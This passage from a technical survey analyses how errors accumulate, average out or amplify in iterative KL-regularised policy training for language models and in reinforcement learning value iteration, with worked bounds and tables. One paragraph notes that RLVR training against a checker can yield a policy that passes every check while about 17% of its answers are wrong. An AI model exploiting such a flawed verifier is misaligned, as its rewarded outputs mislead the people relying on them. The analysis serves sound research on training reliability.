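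Together, the penalties contain log π with weight κ = β(1 + 1/η). Solving as for a single penalty gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = α log π_t(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + (g_t(y) + e_t(y))/κ − c_t,

where α = 1/(1 + η) and c_t is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new log-policy is a weighted average of the two old ones plus the signal divided by κ. At η = 0.1, the previous policy has a weight of 0.91 and the reference policy 0.09. The mirror-descent formula given earlier has the same form, but with weight η on the reference policy instead of η/(1 + η). For small steps the difference is negligible.

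*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses this two-penalty update to train language models. The method samples responses from π_t and fits the new policy to the formula by weighted regression. Its α is the weight on the initial policy, and its β is our κ.

### When the signal stays the same

Take a fixed reward, so that g_t = g in every round. Without errors, the recursion stops moving at the policy π* ∝ π_ref exp(g/β), because κ(1 − α) = β. This is the solution of a single exact update without the second penalty. Let d_t(y) be the difference between log π_t(y) and log π*(y), leaving out constants that are equal for all responses. Subtracting the equation for π* from the recursion gives

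d_{t+1} = α d_t + e_t/κ,

and after T rounds

d_T = α^T d_0 + (e_{T−1} + α e_{T−2} + … + α^{T−1} e_0)/κ.

Each round multiplies the older errors by α. At β = η = 0.1, κ is 1.1, so one bad batch with an error of 0.5 initially shifts the log-probability by 0.45. Twenty rounds later, the remaining shift is 0.07.

If the error is a bias of size ε that repeats in every round, the geometric series adds up to at most

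ε/(κ(1 − α)) = ε/β.

The bound does not depend on the step size. Smaller steps add less of the bias in each round, but bias from earlier rounds also decays more slowly, and the two effects cancel. The bound applies before normalisation. If the signal is ε too high for one response and ε too low for another, their log-odds end up wrong by 2ε/β.

Zero-mean noise does depend on the step size. If e_t has standard deviation s and is independent from round to round, the variances add up to s²/(κ²(1 − α²)), which leaves a standard deviation of

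(s/β) √(η/(2 + η)).

This is the noise left after averaging (2 + η)/η independent signals, or 21 at η = 0.1. Reducing η to 0.01 cuts the noise to about a third, but the policy then takes 70 rounds instead of 7 to cover half the distance to its target.

The next table shows both kinds of error for β = 0.1, η = 0.1 and s = ε = 0.05. The columns for a score gap of 1 show how far training has moved the log-odds of two responses whose rewards differ by 1. The last three columns are for training without the fixed reference, where the only penalty is towards the previous policy and has strength β/η = 1.

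| Rounds | Fixed reference: score gap of 1 | Bias | Noise | No fixed reference: score gap of 1 | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.50 |

With the fixed reference, bias levels off at an error floor of ε/β = 0.5, which changes the odds of a response by a factor of 1.65. Noise levels off at an error floor of 0.11, a factor of 1.12. Under a constant bias, the policy converges to the exact solution for the biased reward, so the one-round bound from the previous section still applies, and the loss in J is at most ε²/(2β) = 0.0125. A hundred rounds with the same bias therefore reduce J by no more than a single exact update with it would. The noise lowers J by at most about 0.0006 on average.

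Unfinished updates can be worse. Suppose the optimiser misses the prescribed log-policy by δ, in the same direction every round. Each miss is equivalent to a signal error of κδ, so the misses accumulate to κδ/β = (1 + 1/η)δ, which is 11δ at η = 0.1 and 101δ at η = 0.01. Small steps average out label noise, but they also let a fitting error of fixed size accumulate over more rounds. An optimiser that covers the same share of the distance each round, say 80% in log-probabilities, still reaches the same π* but takes more rounds.

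### When nothing pulls back

Without the fixed reference, α is 1 and the recursion only adds:

log π_T = log π_0 + (η/β)(Tg + e_0 + … + e_{T−1}), up to a constant.

Bias grows in proportion to T and noise in proportion to √T. The learned score gap also grows in proportion to T, so in the table the bias stays at 5% of the gap, while the noise falls from 5% to 0.5% of it. The policy keeps getting more extreme, but its error does not grow relative to what it has learned.

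*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how errors carry over in iterative DPO when the reference is refreshed each round. Noisy preferences distort one round's policy, and that policy becomes the reference in the next round's objective, which carries the distortion forward. The paper adds that such errors may be progressively amplified, but the recursion alone explains only why they persist. With a fixed preference signal, an old error stays at its original size and grows only if later rounds repeat it. For errors to be amplified, the signal must change in response to the policy.

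Without a fixed reference, the number of rounds plays the role of the KL coefficient, as in DPO with a refreshed reference. In the table, the policy trained this way has the same score gap and bias after ten rounds as the fixed-reference method eventually reaches. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the number of rounds. To reach the policy that one update with coefficient β_eff would give, a developer can run about β/β_eff rounds with a larger coefficient β. Rounding to the nearest whole number shifts the log-odds by at most half of what one round adds. Running several rounds has an advantage over a single aggressive update because each round draws new responses from a better policy, but stopping late has the same effect as setting β too low.

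### When the signal depends on the policy

The reward stays fixed only in a special case. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO solution is the same for every sampling distribution that includes all responses if and only if the true preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise the fitted scores depend on the samples, as in the earlier cyclic example. IPO's formula shows this dependence directly, because its signal is the win rate against the sampled responses.

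Sampling can distort the result even when the labels contain no errors. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, while Y beats Z 90% of the time. X is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other one. If 80% of the samples are Z and 10% each are X and Y, Y has a win rate of 81% and X only 59%, so IPO starting from a uniform reference policy makes Y the most probable response. Another round can repair this, because once most samples are Y, X has the higher win rate. Chen and colleagues prove that for any given preferences with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution puts that winner first, but no single distribution does so for all such preferences.

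To study repeated rounds, they let the policy influence both the reference and the samples. In round t, the reference is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α). The two responses in each comparison come from the mixture

μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0,

where λ is the *on-policy share*, the proportion of samples from the current policy, and π_0 is a fixed source of other responses. A single KL penalty of strength κ towards the mixed reference is the same as the two penalties above. The update is therefore the same recursion with the signal g_t(y) = P(y ≻ μ_t). Chen and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, which is 1/κ here. Their main results assume exact preferences, so all the instabilities below can occur with e_t = 0.

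### When the rounds contract

Under what condition do two different starting policies end up in the same place? Chen and colleagues measure distance by subtracting from each log-probability the average over all responses and taking the Euclidean norm of the difference. The recursion multiplies the part of the distance that comes from log π_t by α. The rest comes through the win rates, in three steps:

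- A change in log-probabilities changes the probabilities by at most half as much. The derivative of the probabilities is a covariance matrix, and no direction of unit length has a variance above ½.
- Only the share λ of this change reaches the samples.
- The preference table turns a change in samples into a change in win rates. Write à for the table with ½ subtracted from every entry, and ‖Ã‖ for the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The subtracted ½ affects all win rates equally, so normalisation removes it.

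After division by κ, the distance shrinks by at least the factor L = α + λ‖Ã‖/(2κ). The update is a contraction if L < 1. Multiplying this condition by κ and using κ(1 − α) = β gives

β > λ‖Ã‖/2.

In this form, the condition does not depend on the step size. It requires the pull towards the fixed reference to be stronger than the feedback through the samples. With no fixed reference, β is zero, so the condition fails whenever λ‖Ã‖ is positive.

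It takes one more line to include errors. If the Euclidean norm of e_t, after subtracting its average, is at most ε, the distance from the fixed point satisfies

distance_{t+1} ≤ L · distance_t + ε/κ.

Summing the geometric series, the accumulated error is at most

ε/(κ(1 − L)) = ε/(β − λ‖Ã‖/2).

With λ = 0, this is the earlier floor of ε/β. The feedback reduces the denominator, as if it cancelled part of the KL penalty. Discounted error bounds in reinforcement learning have the same geometric structure.

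The Euclidean norm is hard to bound usefully for language models. Chen and colleagues prove that ‖Ã‖ is at most (K − 1)/2 for K responses, but a real prompt has so many possible responses that this bound is too large to be of much use. They get a smaller bound, d/2, if each response is tied 50–50 with all but at most d others, but few responses to a real prompt would meet that condition.

Measuring errors by their span, the largest minus the smallest, avoids the problem. Let m be the largest distance of any preference probability from ½. If the log-probabilities of two policies differ by a quantity of span D, the policies differ in total variation by at most D/4, and the span of the resulting change in win rates is at most mD. The same argument as before then bounds the accumulated span by

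span(e)/(β − λm), provided that β > λm.

Since m never exceeds ½, β > λ/2 is enough to guarantee a contraction for any preferences and any number of responses, but even this condition is demanding. Setting β = 0.1 guarantees a contraction if fewer than 20% of the samples are on-policy, or if every preference is weaker than 60–40.

### A test on rock-paper-scissors

The bounds are far from tight, as a small example shows. Suppose each of three responses beats the next in a cycle with probability 0.7, a margin of a = 0.2 over one half. The reference policy is uniform, and all samples are on-policy. Then ‖Ã‖ = √3 · 0.2 = 0.346, the fixed point is the uniform policy, and the rounds contract if β is above 0.173.

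Near the uniform policy, probabilities change by a third of the change in log-probabilities, so a small constant bias b of length ε leaves a shift x in the log-probabilities that solves βx − (λ/3)Ãx = b. Because the preferences are cyclic, Ãx is at a right angle to x, so the shift has length ε/√(β² + λ²a²/3), which is less than ε/β.

| β | Fixed signal, ε/β | Bound with feedback | Actual shift from a small constant bias |
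|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0ε | 3.1ε | 1.9ε |
| 0.2 | 5.0ε | 37ε | 4.3ε |

At β = 0.2, the bound is almost nine times the actual shift because it assumes that feedback always pushes in the direction of the existing error, whereas in a cycle feedback pushes sideways. Errors that change direction from round to round can cause a larger shift than a constant bias, but near the fixed point at β = 0.2, even the worst sequence of errors produces a shift of only 5.1ε for η = 0.1 and 5.9ε for η = 1.

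Below β = 0.173, the bound says nothing, but the rounds can still be stable. Chen and colleagues calculate how a small deviation from the uniform policy changes in one round. It rotates, and its length changes by the factor √(α² + λ²a²/(3κ²)). If this factor exceeds one, the policy spirals away from the fixed point and keeps oscillating. In terms of β and η, the fixed point is locally stable when

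η(λ²a²/(3β²) − 1) < 2.

| β | Does the contraction condition hold? | Locally stable for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | every η |
| 0.1 | no | η < 6 |
| 0.05 | no | η < 0.46 |
| 0.01 | no | η < 0.015 |

At β = 0.05, a step of η = 0.1 shrinks deviations by 7% per round, while η = 1 increases them by 26%. This calculation covers only policies close to the fixed point. For other starting policies, the earlier result on small exact steps from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* also suggests that small steps help. The theory of proximal-point methods for games explains why they do.

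Without a fixed reference, deviations grow however small the steps are, because the factor that multiplies them each round is √(1 + λ²a²/(3κ²)), which always exceeds one. With a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the previous policy, deviations in this example grow by 0.7% per round and double in about 105 rounds. An error made in the first round grows with them, which cannot happen when the signal is fixed.

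DPO is more sensitive than IPO in this example. Its signal is the fitted Bradley–Terry score, which changes by 0.04 when the preference probability changes by 0.01 near 50%. Chen and colleagues find that DPO oscillates in the same way as IPO, but the feedback term in its stability condition is 16 times larger. DPO at β = 0.2 is therefore only as stable as IPO at β = 0.05, so it oscillates if η is above 0.46. Their general contraction condition for DPO is much stricter still, because it divides by the square of the smallest sampling probability.

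### Collapse under transitive preferences

Preferences without cycles can also cause trouble. Chen and colleagues consider *strongly transitive* preferences, which put the responses in an order and never weaken as the distance in that order grows. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. With such preferences, IPO ranks the responses correctly whatever the sampling distribution. But repeated rounds shift the samples towards better responses, which can widen the gaps between them.

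They prove that without a fixed reference, the policy ends up producing only the top response, and its entropy, a measure of diversity, falls to zero. With a fixed reference, some diversity remains, but the policy can come arbitrarily close to this extreme. The outcome depends on βλ/(1 − α) in their notation and λ/β in ours, where the step size again drops out.

Under this translation, the second result need not mean that errors have accumulated, because the optimum of the KL-regularised objective is itself strongly concentrated when β is small. The more practical danger is that a developer lowers β without noticing. Because β = κ(1 − α), the pull towards the fixed reference weakens if the total penalty κ stays the same while the reference follows the current policy more closely. The following table uses the Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C from the earlier examples, with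 a uniform reference policy and on-policy samples.

| Weight α on the current policy, at κ = 1 | β | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 99% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference policy cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because successive rounds dilute its influence. This is true of the initial policy and of any reference the developer abandons, but not of a reference that stays in the objective. At the fixed point, log π = log π_ref + P(y ≻ μ)/β up to a constant, so the reference keeps its full weight. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, training can change the log-odds of two responses by at most 1/β. A reference that makes the best response rare enough would therefore prevent the collapse. The printed bound for IPO omits the reference term, but it is still correct if the reference is uniform or already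 ranks the responses correctly.

Bias has an all-or-nothing effect when there is no fixed reference. In the same example, B's win rate is between 0.15 and 0.23 above A's, whatever the policy. A constant bias below 0.075 per response cannot reverse this order, so the policy still ends up producing only B. Overrating A by 0.12 and underrating B by 0.12 does reverse it, and the policy ends up producing only A. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the same bias would change the log-odds by about 0.24.

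### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

To see how common these patterns are, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 responses that people scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they picked one of the five attributes at random and converted the score difference into a probability with the sigmoid function. Using different attributes for different pairs can create cycles, because one response may win on correctness and another on coherence.

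Of the resulting tables, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 were cyclic. The researchers left out the rest and ran the recursion for 3,000 rounds on each remaining table, starting from a uniform policy. On the cyclic tables, oscillations became stronger on average as α or λ/κ increased, but their strength varied widely between tables. On the transitive tables, the same increases reduced the final entropy to nearly zero.

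Only 1.6% of the tables were cyclic, even though the way they were constructed makes cycles likely. Tied scores may have hidden some cycles, since a tie gives exactly 50%. Still, concentration looks like a more common problem than oscillation in these data. When the researchers varied only λ, more on-policy sampling slightly increased the final entropy on the transitive tables. This does not contradict their theorem, because its lower bound on concentration contains λ(1 − λ), which shrinks once more than half the samples are on-policy.

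A further set of simulations replaced each true probability with an estimate from five simulated comparisons. For a true probability of 73%, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.2. Convergence, oscillation and collapse all still occurred, though the timing and strength of oscillation could vary between draws from the same table. The researchers drew the comparisons once per run and kept them for all 3,000 rounds, so in the terms used here they tested a bias rather than zero-mean noise. All of these simulations used tables with four responses, so they leave out coverage and imperfect optimisation.

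### Refreshed references with answers that can be checked

Even if errors fade only under a fixed reference, there are reasons to refresh it. A fixed reference limits how much the policy can improve, and the optimiser may get stuck. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with exact gradients. It shows that the speed of REINFORCE depends on the coverage of the policies during training as well as that of the initial model. If coverage collapses during training, progress stalls even with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, and the paper argues for resetting the reference.

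The strongest guarantee for refreshed references with imperfect updates is for a simpler problem than learning from preferences. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies tasks such as mathematics, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward is assumed to be correct and does not depend on the policy. The error comes from fitting each update with a limited number of samples.

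In this setting, one number per prompt describes the progress: the probability p of a correct answer. An exact update with coefficient β towards the latest policy multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(1/β). If every round misses the resulting log-odds by at most some amount u, then after k rounds

log-odds of success ≥ initial log-odds + k(1/β − u).

The errors add up, but progress adds up faster as long as u is below 1/β. Starting from a success rate of 10% with β = 1, seven rounds of exact updates raise the rate to 99.2%. With u = 0.3, seven rounds still raise it to at least 94%, and more rounds bring it as close to 100% as desired. Errors in a preference model have no similar threshold below which they are harmless, because the policy may be approaching the wrong response.

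A uniform bound on the log-odds for every prompt is hard to guarantee, so Bai and colleagues also prove a version that averages over prompts. They describe each success rate by the angle φ = arcsin √p, which runs from 0 to π/2. An exact round maps φ to F(φ) = arctan(e^{1/(2β)} tan φ). This function is increasing and concave, with F(0) = 0. As a result, a policy that has reached 90% of the ideal angle before an exact round has at least 90% of the new ideal angle after it. Relative shortfalls from earlier rounds never grow, and each new round adds at most its own error:

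relative shortfall after K rounds ≤ ξ_0/φ*_1 + … + ξ_{K−1}/φ*_K.

Here ξ_k is the angular error made in round k, and φ*_k is the angle after k exact rounds. Early errors matter more because the ideal angle is still small. An error of 0.01 changes the success rate by at most one percentage point. If the success rate again starts at 10% and the error is 0.01 in every round, the relative shortfall after seven rounds is at most 7.3%, so the success rate is at least 96%.

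To turn this into a bound on the average reward, Bai and colleagues relate the angular error to the shortfall D_k of round k in its own KL-regularised objective. Their comparison policy may be any policy whose success rate on each prompt is at most C times the initial one. For a chosen tolerance ε₀ and at least β log(3C/ε₀) rounds, the final policy's reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

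ε₀ + (2π²C/β)(√D_0 + … + √D_{K−1})².

If every D_k is at most ζ, the second term is at most 2π²CK²ζ/β. This bound grows with K² because D_k behaves like a squared error. The constants make the guarantee very conservative. With C = 10, β = 1, ε₀ = 0.05 and seven rounds, each update would have to come within about 0.000005 of its optimum to keep the second term below 0.05.

The complete theorem also bounds how many sampled responses are needed to reach a chosen accuracy. It assumes that the model's token scores are linear in its trainable parameters, that the model can represent the updates exactly, and that the samples come from a policy close to the one being trained. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the initial policy and keeps a correct one if there is any, can serve as the comparison policy with C = N. Under these assumptions, a single answer from the trained policy is nearly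 as reliable as the best of N initial answers.

The guarantee covers only the reward that the checker assigns. Suppose the initial policy gives correct answers 10% of the time and wrong answers that pass the check 2% of the time. Exact updates multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so the final policy passes every check but is wrong about 17% of the time.

Rewards with more than two values are harder to handle, because the success rate no longer describes the whole state of training. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) allows any reward between 0 and 1 and compares the result with the best of K responses from the initial policy. After T refreshed rounds, the bound on the shortfall is β log K/T, which comes from starting at the initial policy, plus a term for imperfect updates. For β = 0.1 and K = 16, the first part falls from 0.28 after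 one round to 0.028 after ten. With imperfect updates, this guarantee applies to the mixture of the policies from all rounds. The guarantee for the final policy alone again requires rewards of 0 or 1, and also a limit on the mismatch between the sampling policy and the trained one.

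## Averaging and error floors in reinforcement learning theory

So far, every response has received its reward or win rate immediately. Most of the older theory of compounding errors covers multi-step tasks, such as a tutoring conversation in which each explanation affects what the child asks next. Here the *state* s is the conversation so far and the *action* a is the next reply. The benefit of a good reply may appear only several turns later, so the learning algorithm has to estimate future rewards, and an error in one estimate carries into the estimates for earlier states.

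The *value function* V^π(s) is the total reward that policy π can expect from state s, with later rewards counting less:

V^π(s) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …].

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − γ). This quantity, the *horizon*, is roughly the number of steps that matter. The examples below use γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so the horizon is 100 and values lie between 0 and 100.

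Most preference training treats the whole response as a single action with nothing after it. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this formulation, called a contextual bandit, which corresponds to γ = 0. The horizon matters again when training divides the task into steps. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a framework for training language models to reason, discounts both the rewards and the KL penalties of successive steps by γ. Averaging works in both the single-action and multi-step settings.

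### Policy iteration without a KL penalty

*Approximate policy iteration* estimates the value function of the current policy and then switches to the *greedy* policy, which always picks the action that looks best under that estimate. The original result on how errors accumulate is Proposition 6.2 in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. *Operator Splitting Value Iteration* (2022) cites it because it covers errors in both steps. If every value estimate is within ε of the truth and every greedy choice is within ε_opt of the best one, the policy eventually falls short of the optimal value by at most

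(2γε + ε_opt)/(1 − γ)².

Two separate effects produce the square. Suppose the greedy step is exact. Errors of ε in opposite directions can make the policy choose an action that is worse by 2γε. The policy can repeat this mistake at every step, which costs up to 2γε/(1 − γ). The next round starts from the damaged policy, but looking one step ahead shrinks the old shortfall by a factor of γ. If d_t is the shortfall after round t, then

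d_{t+1} ≤ γd_t + 2γε/(1 − γ),

and the geometric series over rounds contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,800ε, so an error of 0.005 in values that range up to 100 allows a loss of 99. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) confirms that the constant 2γ/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved, because in some tasks the loss reaches the bound.

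Such tasks are probably unusual. In *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Bertsekas describes the method as stable but not convergent, meaning that the policies may keep changing but stay within the bound. He adds that the bounds are often conservative and that a few rounds usually bring most of the improvement. If the policies converge, the guarantee can improve by a factor of the horizon, according to *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007).

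*Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) analyses a version of policy iteration that moves only part of the way to the greedy policy in each round. These smaller steps reduce oscillation, but the worst-case long-run bound stays the same and the policy needs more rounds to reach it. Alternating between the policies of several rounds while acting does help, because the same policy's error is then not repeated at every step. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) proves that this can improve the guarantee by a factor of order 1 − γ, or about a hundredfold here.

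### How a KL penalty averages the errors

In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) get a similar improvement with a single policy. They study *value iteration*, which looks only one step ahead in each round instead of estimating the current policy's value in full. Without a KL penalty, value iteration's worst-case bound is also 2γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the upper bound on the error of one look-ahead.

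They add a KL penalty of strength κ towards the previous policy. Starting from a uniform policy π_0 and an estimate q_0, each round computes

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximises E_π[q_t] − κ KL(π‖π_t),

q_{t+1} = r + γ E[M_t] + e_{t+1},

where M_t is the maximum reached in the first line, evaluated at the next state. The first line has the familiar solution

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(q_t/κ) ∝ exp((q_0 + … + q_t)/κ).

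The policy therefore depends on the sum of all past estimates, as it did for single-step rewards without a fixed reference. In a task with many steps, however, e_1 also affects q_2, which affects q_3, and so on. To see that the errors still average, define

S_t = κ log Σ_a exp((q_0(a) + … + q_t(a))/κ).

The normalising constant of π_t is exp(S_{t−1}/κ), so the maximum is

M_t = κ log Σ_a π_t(a) exp(q_t(a)/κ) = S_t − S_{t−1}.

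When we add up the estimates from k rounds, all the intermediate S terms cancel. With |A| possible actions, this leaves

q_1 + … + q_k = kr + γ E[S_{k−1} − κ log|A|] + e_1 + … + e_k.

Now divide by k. Let q̄ be the average estimate. S_{k−1}/k differs from the largest q̄(a) by at most κ log|A|/k, so

q̄ = r + γ E[max_a q̄(a)] + (e_1 + … + e_k)/k + terms that shrink as 1/k.

Without the last two parts, this is the *Bellman optimality equation*, which only the optimal values satisfy. The average estimate thus behaves as if its only lasting error were the average of all the errors. A greedy policy based on values that satisfy this equation to within ρ loses at most 2ρ/(1 − γ), so the bound has one factor of the horizon instead of two.

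Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, restate the resulting theorem with its constants. After k rounds, the loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · (1/k) · ( ‖e_1 + … + e_k‖ + 2q_max + κγ log|A| ).

Here ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value over all states and actions, and q_max is the largest size of any estimate. This bound sums the errors before taking the norm, so positive and negative errors can cancel. If the errors alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, their contribution goes to zero, whereas the older bound counts each one as 0.1.

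A bias of size ε in every round can now cause a loss of 200ε instead of 19,800ε. Averaging over k rounds reduces the standard deviation of zero-mean noise from s to s/√k for each action. After 10,000 rounds, this corresponds to a loss of about 2s, or somewhat more because the norm takes the largest error across all states and actions.

However, the penalty slows convergence. With q_max = 100, the second term in the bound is 40,000/k, so it takes 40,000 rounds to fall to 1. Without the penalty, the initial shortfall shrinks by a factor of γ each round, as in the finite-time bound in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), and a shortfall of 100 falls below 1 after 459 rounds. The averaging theorem also assumes exact policy updates, and Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks.

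### A floor with two kinds of error

Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, keep a fixed regulariser in the objective, which can be a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. In that case their method is the two-penalty update from the previous section, with the value Q^{π_t} in place of the reward. In the notation used here, exact updates shrink their bound on the distance from the optimum in each round by the factor

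1 − (1 − α)(1 − γ), where α = 1/(1 + η).

At η = 0.1, halving the bound takes about 760 rounds, compared with 7 when γ = 0.

They then allow two errors: every action value may be wrong by up to ε_eval, and every update may fall short of the maximum of its own objective by up to ε_opt. The policy still approaches the optimum at the same rate until it reaches an error floor. With a KL penalty, the floor for the loss in regularised action value is

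(γ/(1 − γ)) · [ (2 + γε_eval/(β(1 − γ))) ε_eval + (1 + 4γ(1 + 1/η)/(1 − γ)) ε_opt ].

The table gives this floor for β = 0.1 and exact updates. The middle column shows the general bound for policy iteration, which does not use the KL penalty.

| Evaluation error ε_eval | 2γε_eval/(1 − γ)² | Floor with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 11.8 |

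The improvement is largest for small errors because the part of the floor with two horizon factors is quadratic in ε_eval, like the one-round bound of ε²/(2β).

Optimisation errors increase this bound much more. The coefficient of ε_opt is about 430,000 at η = 0.1 and 4 million at η = 0.01. It includes the same factor, 1 + 1/η, by which repeated misses accumulated in the single-step recursion.

For single-action responses, γ is zero and the bound on action values vanishes, because an action's value is just its reward. Zhan and colleagues also bound the policy's distance from the optimal policy. With exact updates and γ = 0, the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities eventually sum to at most 2ε_eval/β. This agrees with the earlier result that a repeated bias shifts log-odds by at most 2ε/β.

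The signal here changes with the policy, as it does in preference games. But Zhan and colleagues prove that an exact update never lowers the regularised value of any state, so the changes are never for the worse. Preference games have no such guarantee, because the opponent's policy can change too.

In practice, the learner has to estimate values from samples, which makes a long horizon even more demanding. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2025) combines mirror descent with a single look-ahead per round. It guarantees that the last policy is within a chosen distance of the optimum after a number of samples proportional to (1 − γ)^−7. Earlier analyses needed (1 − γ)^−8, a hundred times as many at γ = 0.99. An older guarantee for the average over rounds needs only (1 − γ)^−5.

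### Do the errors cancel?

Zhan and colleagues assume that every error can be as large as ε_eval in the worst direction. Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025) object in *StaQ* that this analysis favours having no KL penalty towards the previous policy, whereas Vieillard and colleagues found that the penalty averages errors. The objection applies to the general bound of Zhan and colleagues. In the sharper bound above, the evaluation part does not depend on the step size, so the penalty has no effect on it. Both bounds allow the same bias in every round, which averaging cannot reduce.

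Davey and colleagues therefore keep track of the individual errors. Their objective contains an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, as well as the penalty towards the previous policy. The error floor then depends on the moving average

E_t = (1 − α)(e_t + αe_{t−1} + α²e_{t−2} + …).

For value iteration, if the moving average of the errors, E_t, has size ε, the performance loss can still reach 2ε/(1 − γ)², or 20,000ε when γ = 0.99. This bound again contains a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), so averaging helps only if E_t is smaller than the individual errors. The analysis also extends to policy iteration, where an additional error arises if the estimates overrate a bad action or underrate a good one. Errors that are the same for all states and actions do not contribute to this additional error.

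Vieillard and colleagues' bound goes to zero if each error averages zero given everything before it. Davey and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this condition holds in practice. Training usually continues with the same neural network, whose mistakes can persist, and successive rounds often share much of their data. Preference training has the same problem if a developer keeps one preference model and adds new comparisons to the old ones.

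The researchers tested the effect on Pendulum and MountainCar, two small control tasks. The ShinRL software library converts these tasks into finite tables, which let them compute the exact values and therefore the exact errors. In each round, a neural network learned new values over 5,000 gradient steps, using targets from the previous network. The policy updates were exact, with penalties equivalent to η = 0.03. The researchers then subtracted the largest absolute entry in the latest error from the largest absolute entry in the weighted average of the last M errors. Over 50 random seeds, this difference fell below zero as training progressed, so the average error became smaller than the latest one.

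That is evidence against a purely repeated bias, but it leaves room for strong correlation. Suppose the errors have constant variance and their correlation is c between neighbouring rounds, c² two rounds apart, and so on. With η = 0.03 and a long memory, averaging would have the following effect:

| Correlation c | Standard deviation after averaging, relative to one error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
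| 0.9 | 47% |
| 1 | 100% |

The difference would typically be negative in the first three cases. It could also be negative if errors grew during training, since the average would then include older, smaller errors. Measuring the correlations directly would distinguish between these explanations.

The game experiments provide less direct evidence. Exact averaging requires keeping every past value network. StaQ instead keeps only the last M and adjusts their weights to add up to one. Davey and colleagues prove that the effect of this truncation shrinks exponentially with M. On five small arcade-style games, with 20 seeds per algorithm and game, performance improved almost steadily with M, and at M = 300 it was virtually the same as with all the networks. With M = 1, which amounts to no penalty for moving away from the previous policy, training was sometimes unstable, causing performance to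 collapse. These results fit the averaging explanation, although slower policy changes may also have helped.

Storing 300 small networks added less than an hour to a run of about ten hours. Storing 300 copies of a large language model would take far more memory. Fitting a single new policy in each round removes the need to store these copies but brings back optimisation error.

### Raising the penalty when errors are large

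A constant penalty gives every round the same weight in the average, even if one round's estimate is much worse than the others. Kitamura and colleagues construct an example in which the error is zero except in every hundredth round, when it is a random number between 0 and 100. Because the errors are never negative, they don't cancel, and their average approaches 0.5. In simulated mazes, each large error disrupted the policy when the penalty was small, while a large penalty slowed learning even in the error-free rounds.

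Their remedy is to change the strength κ_t from round to round. They prove a version of the averaging theorem in which the plain average becomes

(e_1/κ_1 + … + e_k/κ_k) / (1/κ_1 + … + 1/κ_k),

so a stronger penalty gives that round's error less weight. The new bound also contains a term that grows when 1/κ_t changes abruptly. They therefore raise the penalty immediately after a large error but lower it gradually:

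κ_t = max(c₁‖e_t‖, c₂κ_{t−1}), with c₂ slightly below 1.

With c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0.9, an error of 50 raises the penalty to 100. If no further errors occur, the penalty takes 44 rounds to fall back to 1.

With these settings, *geometric value iteration* reached its smallest loss in the mazes after about 50 rounds and then stayed below 0.001. A constant penalty of 50 took around 1,000 rounds to approach the same loss. A penalty of 30 was faster, but the loss oscillated and exceeded 0.01. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Kitamura and colleagues tuned its two constants for the best result and the errors were artificial.

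Because ‖e_t‖ is unknown in practice, the version for neural networks replaces it with the largest *temporal-difference error* in a batch of data. A temporal-difference error is the gap between an estimated value and the target computed from the reward and the next state's estimated value. Over five seeds, learning was more stable with this version than with constant penalties on CartPole and a simplified Pendulum, two of the three control tasks.

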